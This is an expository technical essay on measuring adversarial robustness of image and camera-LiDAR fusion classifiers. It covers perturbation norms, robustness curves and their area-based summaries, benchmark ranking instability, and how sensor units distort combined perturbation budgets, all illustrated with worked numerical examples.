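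An attack's settings can also inflate the measured L2 size. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a common choice for L2, has a parameter κ that sets how confidently the model must misclassify the input. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* points out that κ must be zero to find the smallest perturbation. With a higher κ, the attack searches past the decision boundary and returns a perturbation larger than the minimum.

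### Which inputs enter the average?

Researchers sometimes average L2 over successful attacks only, which can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose they attack a robust model and a fragile one, each on 1,000 inputs it initially gets right, and count an attack as failed if it finds no perturbation smaller than 2.0. They succeed on 10 per cent of the robust model's inputs, at a mean size of 0.3, and on 90 per cent of the fragile model's, at a mean size of 1.0. These means make the robust model look more than three times as easy to fool, because they leave out the failed attacks, 900 on the robust model and 100 on the fragile one. If each failure counts as 2.0, the mean is 1.83 for the robust model and 1.10 for the fragile one.

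The bias arises because attacks succeed mostly on inputs that are easy to break. Making a model more robust can even lower its score. If an attack breaks three inputs at sizes 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the mean over successes is 0.6. If a defence then prevents the attack from breaking the last two, the mean falls to 0.2.

Averaging perturbation size over successful attacks only does little harm when nearly every attack succeeds. *PDPGD* (2021), which introduces a minimum-norm attack, averages this way, but all the attacks it compares succeeded every time except for one attack on one model. In other cases, the success rate has to be reported alongside the mean. Another option is to compare sizes only on inputs where both attacks succeeded, as Shirian and colleagues did when they compared how visible two kinds of perturbation were. This keeps the inputs the same but leaves out those that are hardest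 to attack.

A median over all inputs is less sensitive to failed attacks than a mean is. In an example with seven inputs, the model gets one wrong before the attack, the attack breaks five at sizes 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and it fails on the last. If the initial error counts as zero, the median is 0.4, however far the last input's true distance exceeds the others. The mean is 0.63 if the failure counts as 2.0 and 1.77 if it counts as 10. For a model that withstands the attack on most inputs, however, the median shows only that the typical distance exceeds the search limit. It also doesn't show how small a perturbation is enough to break the weakest inputs.

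As with attack success rate, the mean distance depends on whether it includes inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack. Counting these as zero mixes in clean accuracy, because the mean over all inputs equals clean accuracy times the mean over the initially correct ones. A model with 95 per cent clean accuracy and a mean distance of 0.60 on its initially correct inputs scores 0.57, while one with 80 per cent and 0.70 scores 0.56. The first model ranks higher only if the errors count as zero. Including the zeros is convenient, however, because the median distance is then the budget at which accuracy under attack falls to half, and the mean is the area under the robustness curve.

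### Does L2 track what people notice?

L2 size is a poor guide to whether a change leaves an image looking the same to a person, although that is the usual argument for a small budget. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives simple counterexamples. Shifting or rotating an image slightly makes a large difference in any Lp norm, but people barely see it. Removing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm stays small.

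Experiments with people support this. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected human ratings of how faithful adversarial images were to the originals, and concluded that Lp norms do not correlate with these ratings. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no value of p from zero to infinity fits human perception. Several alternatives also failed to fit, including distances between the features that a deep network computes.

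The evidence on that last point is mixed. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested LPIPS, a distance that also comes from a network's features, on seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS computed with one particular network correlated with how noticeable the changes were (r = 0.94). The two findings may be compatible, because the study that rejected such distances looked at very small changes, and a measure can separate faint attacks from obvious ones without predicting which faint ones people will notice.

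Researchers keep using L2 and other Lp norms because they are precise and easy to compute. Carlini and colleagues concede that a model robust to small Lp changes may not be robust to realistic attacks, but they think a model that lacks Lp robustness is almost certainly vulnerable to realistic attacks too. *RobustBench* (2020) likewise calls Lp robustness necessary but not sufficient.

Invisibility may be the wrong test for perturbations to a fused classifier in a car. A sticker that covers 5 per cent of a 224×224 image and changes each value there by 0.5 has an L2 size of about 43, far above the usual budget of 3.0, yet it is easy to make and drivers may ignore it. Nobody looks at a LiDAR's points before the model processes them, so the budget for that sensor has to be based on how an attacker could physically alter the measurements.

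## How is an accuracy-versus-perturbation curve built and read?

An accuracy-versus-perturbation curve, or robustness curve, gives a model's accuracy under attack at every budget instead of one. For each test input, let d be the minimum distance, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong. If the model is wrong before any attack, d is zero. An attacker with budget ε can break every input whose distance is ε or less, so the curve is

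ρ(ε) = share of test inputs with d > ε.

Scionis and colleagues define the curve this way. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, plot the share of inputs the model gets wrong, so their curve rises where this one falls. They also define a "margin curve", which counts every input whose label an attacker can change, whether or not the label was right. The margin curve starts at zero for every model, so it doesn't show clean accuracy. Cinà and colleagues call the falling version a "security evaluation curve".

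### Two ways to build it

One way to build the curve is to run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at a series of budgets and plot the accuracy at each. This is simple but slow, because every point needs a new run. Carlini and colleagues suggest a faster binary search on each input, which tries a middle budget, then a smaller one if the attack worked or a larger one if it failed. Finding the smallest successful budget between 0 and 4 to within 1/16 takes six runs this way, compared with 64 on an evenly spaced grid.

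The other way is to run a minimum-norm attack once on each input and sort the distances it finds. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an addition to a software library for attacks, recommended this for plotting error against budget. With n inputs, accuracy starts at the clean accuracy and falls by 1/n at each distance in the sorted list, so one run per input gives the accuracy at every budget.

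If both attacks were perfect, the two methods would give the same curve. Real attacks miss some perturbations, so both measured curves lie on or above the true one. Scionis and colleagues compared a set of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that *RobustBench* uses at a fixed budget. They tested both on 13 image classifiers that they had not used to choose the minimum-norm set. At the standard L2 budgets, the minimum-norm attacks left accuracy 1.5 percentage points lower on average than AutoAttack did. Under L∞, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower.

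The set of minimum-norm attacks was allowed 12,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the model) per image to produce a whole curve. AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries under L2, depending on the model, to produce a single point.

### What the shape means

Suppose two models, A and B, each classify the same ten inputs correctly before any attack, with these minimum distances:

- A: 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2
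- B: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves.

| Budget ε | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 0% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 20% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% |

A is more accurate from ε = 0.1 until the curves cross at 1.0, and B is more accurate from there to 3.0. A paper that tested only at ε = 0.5 would report A ahead, with 90 per cent to B's 60, while one that tested only at ε = 1.3 would report B ahead, with 50 per cent to A's 0.

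The curve starts at the clean accuracy. Its slope at a given budget shows how many inputs have their minimum distance near that budget. A's curve is almost flat up to 0.9 and then falls steeply, because nine of its ten distances lie between 0.9 and 1.2. B loses half its inputs by 0.6 and none between 0.6 and 1.5. The tail is the inputs that are hardest to break, and the curve reaches zero at the largest distance in the set. That point is a poor basis for comparing models because it depends on a single input, even in a test set of 10,000.

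Carlini and colleagues advise extending the axis until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit on size, an attacker can always succeed, if only by replacing the input with one from another class. This argument assumes that the attacker controls the whole input, which isn't true of a single-sensor attack on a fused classifier. In the toy car detector, for example, no change to the LiDAR alone could fool the model on the scene with a camera value of 0.8. If a test set contains such scenes, the curve for LiDAR attacks levels off above zero and the mean distance is infinite. The height of the plateau is worth reporting, because it is the share of inputs on which the camera alone is enough for the right answer. (If the attacker can alter both sensors, each needs its own budget axis and the curve becomes a surface.)

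### Why the area equals the mean distance

The area under the whole curve is the mean minimum distance. Each of the n inputs adds 1/n to the height of the curve from zero up to its own distance d, and nothing after that. It therefore contributes a strip of height 1/n and width d, and adding up the strips gives

area = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

For A this is 9.5/10 = 0.95, and for B it is 12.6/10 = 1.26. B has the larger area even though A is more accurate at most budgets below 1.0, because B's five largest distances contribute 1.08 of its 1.26.

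An input that the model misclassifies without an attack has a strip of zero width, so clean accuracy affects the area just as it affects the mean distance. If A were tested on ten more inputs and misclassified all of them without an attack, its curve would start at 50 per cent and its area would halve to 0.475. For this reason, Cinà and colleagues warn that areas from models with different clean accuracy are not directly comparable.

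### The case against a single budget

Göpfert and colleagues proposed the curve because a single robustness score depends on the perturbation budget and the norm, and they call both choices somewhat arbitrary. A curve removes the need to choose a budget, but still depends on the norm. They proved that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, because every input's distance to the decision boundary changes by the same factor.

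When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. In one example, all the points lie at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. The L2 curve jumps at a single perturbation budget, while the L1 and L∞ curves change in several steps because the same points lie at different distances under those norms.

Risse and colleagues then showed that the choice of budget changes rankings in practice. They tested five small CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different training method, at three L∞ budgets within the range that papers commonly used. They reported error rates, which convert to these accuracies:

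| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Training on adversarial images | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial images | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four methods meant to improve robustness, training on adversarial images ranks first at the smallest perturbation budget, third at the middle one and last at the largest.

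Testing at two or three budgets doesn't remove the problem in principle. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second. Both classifiers in their construction have perfect clean accuracy. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens with real models, but it means that results at a few budgets can't guarantee which classifier is better at the budgets in between.

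Testing at a single budget can also hide overfitting to that budget, which a curve would reveal. If developers train a model to resist changes up to 0.1, the training may push the decision boundary only just past 0.1. Accuracy at 0.1 then looks excellent, but an attacker allowed slightly larger changes succeeds easily. Risse and colleagues found curves that changed slope near the training budget on a dataset of handwritten digits and another of clothing, which they call a possible sign of such overfitting.

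Despite these arguments, single budgets were the norm. The same paper counted 22 publications on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at only one budget, five at a few, and five across a wide range.

### Thirty image classifiers under four norms

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published the largest test of the idea so far. Besides the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers already compared across norms, they attacked 10 ImageNet classifiers with defences, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. None of the 30 is a fusion model, so the results don't show how often the curves of fused classifiers cross.

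To estimate each curve well, they first ran seven minimum-norm algorithms, many of them from several random starts and aimed at several wrong labels, and kept the smallest distance any run found for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier. It is the lowest curve these attacks produce together, though a better attack might still lower it.

The Attack Optimality Index, which comes from Cinà and colleagues' earlier work, measures how close a cheaper attack gets to the frontier:

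AOI = (box − area from this attack) / (box − area from the frontier).

The area of the box is clean accuracy times the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. An attack that never succeeded within that range would leave this whole area under its curve. For model A, the box is 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 and the frontier area is 0.95. Suppose a weaker attack finds a perturbation of size 1.0 wherever 0.9 would have been enough, and 1.1 wherever 1.0 would have been enough. Its area is 1.0, so its AOI is (1.2 − 1.0)/(1.2 − 0.95) = 0.2/0.25, or 80 per cent.

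Running every attack in full takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks that need less. They used 17 of the models to build the combinations, at each step giving more queries to whichever attack raised the average AOI most per query, and kept 13 for testing. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations averaged 98.9 per cent AOI on the test models under L1 and 99.6 per cent under both L2 and L∞. The combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's AOI on all 13 test models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞.

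The rankings depended heavily on the budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the budget varied. Under L∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two. These figures cover ten budgets, including small ones at which clean accuracy largely decides the order. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models under L∞ that changed order solely at budgets above the standard one, so readers interested in budgets near or above 8/255 or 4/255 have less reason to distrust an L∞ leaderboard than these counts alone would give.

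They introduced the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank the defences without choosing a budget. Their defence frontier is the curve of an imagined model whose minimum distance on each image is the largest of any model in the pool. A model's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. If A's and B's distances above are for the same ten inputs in the same order, the frontier uses the larger distance in each pair, and these distances average 1.48. A's DOI is then 0.95/1.48, or 64 per cent, and B's is 1.26/1.48, or 85 per cent.

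Ranking models by DOI gives different results from ranking them by accuracy at a fixed budget, sometimes very different ones. One CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 changes ranks 14th of 20 at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, with 62.2 per cent accuracy, but third by L2 DOI. The curves of two other models cross beyond that budget. At 0.5, a model trained against L∞ changes has 70.3 per cent accuracy and one trained against three norms together has 58.9 per cent, but the second model has a slightly higher DOI, 60.4 compared with 59.5.

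First place also changes. The model with the best L∞ DOI on CIFAR-10 scores 87.7 to the runner-up's 83.8, but at the standard budget the runner-up leads by 67.9 to 66.7 per cent. That lead amounts to 12 images out of 1,000, so chance could explain it.

Every model's DOI under a given norm has the same denominator, so the index ranks models in the same order as their mean minimum distance, with initial errors counted as zero. Adding a model to the pool can change all the scores but not the order of the existing models. The DOI doesn't require choosing a budget, but it weights all budgets equally up to the point where the frontier reaches zero. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show whether a model is robust to small or large changes, and they advise choosing between models by the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

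The paper lists three limitations. Both frontiers depend on the attacks and models in the pool. Building the attack frontier requires running every attack on the reference models beforehand, and the limit of 12,000 queries does not include this computation. All the attacks follow gradients, so the method can overrate a defence that works by making gradients useless.

They also propose rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so the new model's curve would still be lower after 12,000 queries. But the established model's curve is also an upper estimate, and a stronger attack might lower it further, so this shortcut can't prove that the new model is less robust.

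### Summary numbers and what they favour

A leaderboard needs one number per model, and several summaries of the curve compete for the job. They disagree even about A and B.

| Summary | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full area, or mean distance | 0.95 | 1.26 | B |
| Area up to ε = 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.68 | A |
| Median distance | 1.00 | 1.05 | B |
| Accuracy-robustness area, two classes | 0.40 | 0.18 | A |
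| Accuracy-robustness area, ten classes | 0.83 | 0.96 | B |
| Expected viable performance, threshold 75% | 0.83 | 0.35 | A |
| Expected viable performance, threshold 50% | 0.90 | 0.93 | B |

The median is unaffected by how far the tail extends, but it is unstable when the curve is flat near 50 per cent. B's median of 1.05 is the midpoint of its middle two distances, 0.6 and 1.5. One more fragile input would lower the median to 0.6, and one more robust input would raise it to 1.5.

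Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) introduced the accuracy-robustness area (ARA) in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. The ARA counts only the area above the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 50 per cent for two equally common classes and 10 per cent for ten. They measure perturbations by root-mean-square change per value. The table skips this conversion, which wouldn't affect the order. To compute an ARA, they attack random images until they have 1,000 that the model initially classified correctly, and record a zero for each one it got wrong, so a model with 70 per cent clean accuracy ends up with about 1,429 entries.

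A classifier that gives every input the same label can't be fooled, so on two equally common classes it is right half the time at any budget. The full area under its curve grows without limit as the axis gets longer, but subtracting the naive baseline gives it an ARA of zero.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for a related average in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. A certified radius is a distance within which attacks are mathematically guaranteed to fail, and researchers had been comparing defences by its average over test inputs. They showed that a classifier that gives every input the same answer can get an arbitrarily high average if the certification procedure takes enough samples. They then modified an ordinary training method to concentrate on easy images, partly by discarding hard ones, and reached the highest average yet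 reported on CIFAR-10.

Part of this bias is specific to the defence they studied, which classifies many noisy copies of each input. With that defence, raising the share of copies that get the right label from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 76 per cent. Ordinary minimum distances don't have this property, but their mean can also rise while the most fragile inputs get worse.

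A network can have a higher ARA than another and still be less accurate at small perturbations, as Woods and colleagues' main comparison shows. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 68.4 per cent and an ARA of 0.0197, while a network trained on adversarial images had 90.9 per cent and 0.0124. Their network's ARA was more than 50 per cent higher, but its accuracy was lower at every perturbation up to a root-mean-square change of about 0.013. For CIFAR-10 that is an L2 size of about 0.7, so the other network would have been more accurate at the standard budget of 0.5.

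McCoppin and colleagues responded to this kind of case with expected viable performance (EVP). They argue that a model below some minimum accuracy is useless in practice, so robustness beyond that point should earn nothing. The user chooses a threshold τ, and

EVP = area under the curve from zero to the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ.

Unlike the ARA, this measure counts the full height of the curve down to zero accuracy, but only over the viable range. For users without a threshold in mind, they suggest one that depends on the number of classes, such as 75 per cent for two classes, 25 per cent for ten and 6 per cent for a hundred.

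The best model depends on the threshold τ. On CIFAR-10, McCoppin and colleagues found that an ordinary network had the highest EVP for thresholds above about 95 per cent. Between 85 and 95 per cent, the best was a network trained against L2 changes of 0.25, and at lower thresholds the best networks were those trained against successively larger changes. This dependence makes sense if the application sets the threshold, but if τ is a guess, small differences in it can matter too much. For example, B's EVP is 0.93 at a threshold of 50 per cent but 0.48 at 51 per cent, because its curve stays at exactly 50 per cent from 0.6 to 1.5.

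McCoppin and colleagues also describe ROBY, a tool that measures only the width of the viable range, as a fraction of the range of plausible alterations. With an accuracy threshold of 75 per cent and plausible changes up to 2.0, A would score 0.9/2.0, or 45 per cent, and B 0.4/2.0, or 20 per cent. This score is easy to explain to an engineer, but it treats 76 and 99 per cent accuracy as the same.

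*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) replaces accuracy with confidence. It takes the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, finds the lowest value an attack can reach at each budget, and measures the area under that curve, called the adversarial hypervolume. This can distinguish between weak defences that all have nearly zero accuracy at the standard budget. However, it also depends on how confident a model tends to be. *RobustBench* reports that robust models are markedly underconfident, so their hypervolume could be lower for a reason unrelated to whether the label changes.

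### When the application sets the budget

Advocates of a fixed budget can answer much of this by pointing out that if an attacker can't exceed 0.5, A is the better model and B's advantage at 1.3 is irrelevant. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that an attack of size 2.0 doesn't refute a claim that a model resists L2 changes up to 1.5. *RobustBench* defends its budgets, such as 8/255 under L∞ for CIFAR-10, on the ground that changes this small should not alter the true label of any image.

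Risse and colleagues object that researchers gave no reasons for the usual values. As with L2, a sensible value depends on the data. The closest two images of different classes are 0.88 apart under L∞ in a standard set of handwritten digits but only 0.07 apart in the set of German traffic signs, so a budget of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits but far too large for the signs. This is also a reason not to use the full area under a curve, because the far end may cover changes so large that the original label is no longer right.

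The two positions are easier to reconcile if we think of every summary as an average over possible attackers. McCoppin and colleagues start from a general formula of this kind,

R = ∫ ρ(ε) p(ε) dε,

where p(ε) says how likely each perturbation size is. A fixed budget puts all the probability on one value. The full area, apart from a constant factor, treats every size up to the end of the axis as equally likely, which few people would believe about a real attacker.

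An analyst who knows something about the attacker can choose weights in between. If every budget from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely, the average accuracy is 48 per cent for A and 51 per cent for B, so the choice between them hardly matters. If budgets above 1.0 are very unlikely, A is clearly better. When an application sets a budget, I think accuracy at that value is least misleading when read with the curve on either side, since estimates of what an attacker can do are rarely exact.

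### Coarse grids, short axes and extrapolation

Testing at too few points can hide a crossing between two curves. If a researcher tests A and B only at 0, 1.5 and 3.0 and joins the points with straight lines, B appears at least as good as A everywhere, although A is more accurate from 0.1 to 1.0.

Since accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, its value between two tested budgets must lie between the two results, which limits the possible area under the curve. If the tested budgets are spaced h apart and extend until accuracy reaches zero, the highest and lowest possible areas differ by h times clean accuracy. At a spacing of 0.5, A's area could be anything from 0.65 to 1.15 and B's anything from 0.90 to 1.40, so we can't tell which is larger. At a spacing of 0.1, each range is only 0.1 wide, and the true difference of 0.31 is clear. McCoppin and colleagues reached a similar spacing by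 experiment. Their measure stabilized at L2 spacings below 0.2, and they recommend 0.1 or less. They add that the attack's step size must be smaller than the spacing.

Stopping the axis early favours models that hold up well against small perturbations. A has a larger area under its curve than B when the axis ends anywhere between 0.1 and 1.55, and B has the larger area only when the axis is longer. A truncated area is legitimate if the endpoint is based on the application and is the same for every model, but the endpoint has to appear next to the area.

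Extending a curve beyond the last measurement is riskier. Testing A only at 0 and 0.8 would show accuracy falling from 100 to 90 per cent. A straight line through those points reaches zero at ε = 8 and gives an area of 4.0, more than four times the true value. Woods and colleagues extrapolated from another group's figures to get the ARA of 0.0124 for the network trained on adversarial images. When they trained a similar but slightly smaller network and measured it with their own attack, they got 0.0104. The change of network may account for some of the gap, and the published numbers don't show how much comes from the extrapolation.

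## How can perturbations of different sensors be compared?

If an attacker can alter both the camera and the LiDAR, plotting accuracy against a single budget requires a rule for adding the two changes together. Researchers usually measure image changes in pixel intensity but LiDAR changes in metres, and they often describe radar changes as a percentage of points added or removed. Without a common unit, they cannot say whether an image change of 8/255 of the brightness range is larger or smaller than a LiDAR change of 30 centimetres.

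Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, call image and LiDAR perturbations "not directly comparable" and write their budgets separately, as ε in pixel intensity and γ in metres. Other papers use one number for every sensor. In their KITTI experiments, Yang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/256 on the camera image, the LiDAR depth map and the stereo depth map. That is a sixteenth of the brightness range on the image, but a sixteenth of the distance range on a depth map, or 5 metres if the map covers 80. These settings are fine for comparing defences against the same attack, but they can't show which sensor is the weakest.

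Counting the altered items doesn't help much either. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on recordings with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. Changing eight of each alters about 7 per cent of the video but only 0.01 per cent of the audio.

Giving two sensors the same numerical budget can make a comparison between them misleading. Two studies tested models that recognise events from video and sound, using clips from the Kinetics-Sounds dataset, and each gave both inputs the same L2 budget. *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) used a budget of 0.1. Its model's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 6.6 per cent under video attacks, but only to 85.6 per cent under sound attacks. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used a budget of 1.0 and found the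 reverse. Its ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.3 to 61.6 per cent under video attacks and to 11.0 per cent under sound attacks.

Both teams attribute the result to the input their model relied on most, which was video for Li, Qu and colleagues and sound for Yang, Wei and colleagues. Both explanations could be right, since the networks differ. But the scale of the inputs may differ too, and then the same L2 budget would allow a larger relative change to one input than to the other.

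### When the number of points changes

The size of a change can be hard to define even for a single LiDAR or radar sensor. L2 is calculated by subtracting each original value from its altered version, so each altered point must be matched to an original one. This works if the attacker only moves points, but added points have no originals to subtract. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) therefore uses L2 for attacks that shift points and other measures for attacks that add them.

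These other measures match each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. For an original cloud S and an altered cloud S′, Xiang and colleagues define

Hausdorff distance = the maximum, over all points y in S′, of min ‖x − y‖²

Chamfer measurement = the average, over all points y in S′, of min ‖x − y‖²

where the minimum is over all points x in S. The only difference is whether we take the worst point or the average point. Because of the squares, both are in square metres if the coordinates are in metres. Xiang and colleagues also count how many added points lie more than a set distance from the original object.

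Suppose a LiDAR records 100 points on a flat wall. One attacker adds a single point 2 metres in front of the wall, and another moves all 100 points forward by 20 centimetres. Chamfer distance, which here averages the squared distances, is about 0.04 for both attacks (4/101 and 0.2²). Hausdorff distance, which takes the largest squared distance, is 4 for the first attack and 0.04 for the second. *Eidos* (Zhang et al., 2024) describes Chamfer as less effective when a few points are outliers, and Hausdorff as giving outliers more weight.

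Set distances also treat movement along a surface differently from L2. If the 100 points are in a row, 10 centimetres apart, and each slides 10 centimetres along the wall, all but the last land where a neighbour was. The Chamfer measurement is 0.0001, although the L2 size is 1 metre. The wall still has the same shape, which *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) gives as a reason to prefer Chamfer for measuring how visible an attack is.

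The formulas above only check whether each altered point is near an original one, so deleting points never increases the distance. An attacker could delete every point on a pedestrian and the distance would still be zero. Xiang and colleagues left out the reverse check, from original points to altered ones, because they didn't allow their attacker to modify or remove the original points. Studies of disappearing objects need to include it.

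Copying existing points in a point cloud gives a distance of zero, even when the distance is measured in both directions. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) starts an attack from such copies because they don't change the output of the network it studies. They might change the output of a model that uses point density.

### Two sensors and a linear model

A linear model shows exactly where the units enter. Suppose the score is

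s = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + b

and the model keeps its label as long as s is above zero. The term wᵢ·xᵢ is the weighted sum of the values from sensor i. Let m be the score on a clean input, which we call the margin. After the attack, the score is m + w₁·δ₁ + w₂·δ₂.

For a perturbation of a given L2 size, the attacker lowers the score most by changing each value in proportion to its weight, with the opposite sign. A perturbation of size εᵢ to sensor i then lowers the score by εᵢ‖wᵢ‖, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the L2 norm of that sensor's weights.

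- If the attacker alters only sensor i, the smallest perturbation that flips the label has size dᵢ = m/‖wᵢ‖.
- If each sensor has its own budget, the label flips when ε₁‖w₁‖ + ε₂‖w₂‖ reaches m.
- If we treat both inputs as one long list of values with one L2 budget, the smallest perturbation has size m/√(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²).

Dividing the condition for separate budgets by m gives

ε₁/d₁ + ε₂/d₂ ≥ 1.

Each fraction divides pixel intensity by pixel intensity or metres by metres, so the units cancel. An attacker who can make half the necessary change on each sensor will succeed, whatever the units. The combined L2 distance depends on the units, because it adds squared pixel intensities to squared metres.

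Yang, Wei and colleagues proved a similar result for networks that extract features from each sensor, join them and apply a linear classifier. In place of ‖wᵢ‖, they multiply how much weight the classifier gives to the sensor's features by how fast those features can change with the input. This product, which they call the vulnerability indicator, limits how much the score can change per unit of perturbation. Their formulas therefore give a distance within which no attack can succeed, but the true minimum distance may be larger. The indicator also depends on units, since it measures change in the score per pixel value or per metre.

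### Changing the unit can reverse a ranking

Suppose two linear models take LiDAR distances in metres and both have a margin of 4 on some input. Model A has weight norms of 1 for the camera and 4 for the LiDAR, and model B has 2 and 2. If we switch to decimetres, each LiDAR value becomes ten times as large. Dividing the LiDAR weights by ten then keeps every score the same, but it changes the norms to 1 and 0.4 for A, and 2 and 0.2 for B.

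| Smallest successful change | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 4.00 | 2.00 | A |
| LiDAR only, in metres | 1.00 | 2.00 | B |
| LiDAR only, in decimetres | 10.00 | 20.00 | B |
| Combined L2, LiDAR in metres | 0.97 | 1.41 | B |
| Combined L2, LiDAR in decimetres | 3.71 | 1.99 | A |

The combined distance ranks B first when LiDAR shifts are measured in metres and A first when they are measured in decimetres. With a unit of half a metre, they tie at 1.79. In metres, a large shift of the LiDAR points is a small number, so the attacker mostly uses the LiDAR, where A is weak. In decimetres, the number for the same shift is ten times larger, so the attacker mostly uses the camera, where B is weak.

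Standardising the inputs doesn't solve the problem. Dividing every LiDAR value by the standard deviation of the LiDAR data makes that standard deviation the unit, so the ranking could depend on whether the data came from narrow streets or open motorways.

Changing the unit does not affect the single-sensor rankings or results with a separate budget for each sensor. Suppose the attacker has a camera budget of 1 and a LiDAR budget of 0.8 metres. The attacker can lower A's score by 1 + 3.2 = 4.2, which flips the label, but B's score by only 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. In decimetres, the LiDAR budget becomes 8 and its effect on A's score is 8 × 0.4, which is still 3.2.

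### The robustness surface

The robustness surface extends the robustness curve to two sensors by giving each its own axis:

ρ(ε₁, ε₂) = share of test inputs that stay correct under every attack with ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖δ₂‖ ≤ ε₂.

The surface that plots accuracy against the two sensors' perturbation budgets starts at the clean accuracy at (0, 0) and cannot rise as either budget grows. Changing one budget's unit from metres to decimetres relabels its axis without changing any of the accuracies.

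A published curve is normally one slice of this surface. A curve for camera attacks runs along the edge where the LiDAR budget is zero, and a curve for LiDAR attacks runs along the other edge. A curve for joint attacks crosses the interior, usually along a straight line where the two budgets keep a fixed ratio. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (2020) raised one L∞ budget on a colour camera, an infrared camera and both together, which covers the two edges and the diagonal. (A combined L2 budget is an exception, since it lets the attacker divide the budget differently for each input. The resulting accuracy can't be higher than the surface at any division the budget allows.)

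The main plots in *MMCert* show four slices through the interior of the surface, in which the attacker changes one, two, three or four times as many audio frames as video frames. The defence classifies many random samples of the video and audio frames and takes a majority vote, so that some predictions can be proved to survive an attack. When the attacker changes eight frames of each type, the defence guarantees a correct answer on more than 40 per cent of test inputs, but at ten of each it guarantees none. These values are lower bounds on the true surface, whereas testing with attacks gives upper bounds.

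Some papers give only a few points. *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection* (2021) reports these attack success rates for two car detectors:

| Attack | Cascaded detector | Fusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The fusion detector is much harder to fool through the LiDAR alone, but easier to fool through the image alone or both together. Testing only the LiDAR would therefore rank the detectors in the opposite order from testing only the image.

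The edges of the surface, where only one sensor is perturbed, don't determine its shape in the middle, where both are. Suppose a model answers "car" whenever either sensor shows a car, and it is tested on scenes where both do. Altering one sensor can never make it miss the car, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent along both edges. Small changes to both sensors may make it miss the car, but finding out requires a joint attack. The edges do set an upper limit on accuracy in the middle, because accuracy under a joint attack can't exceed accuracy under either of the single-sensor attacks it includes.

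Measuring the whole surface with ten budgets per sensor takes 100 runs of a fixed-budget attack for two sensors and 1,000 for three. It takes less computation to choose a few ratios between the budgets and find the smallest successful attack along each. One ratio isn't enough, because which model is more robust can depend on the ratio. Model A's label flips once ε₁ + 4ε₂ reaches 4, and model B's once 2ε₁ + 2ε₂ reaches 4. These two lines cross at a camera budget of 1.33 and a LiDAR budget of 0.67 metres, a ratio of 2 to 1. A is more robust than B at higher ratios of camera to LiDAR budget, and less robust at lower ones.

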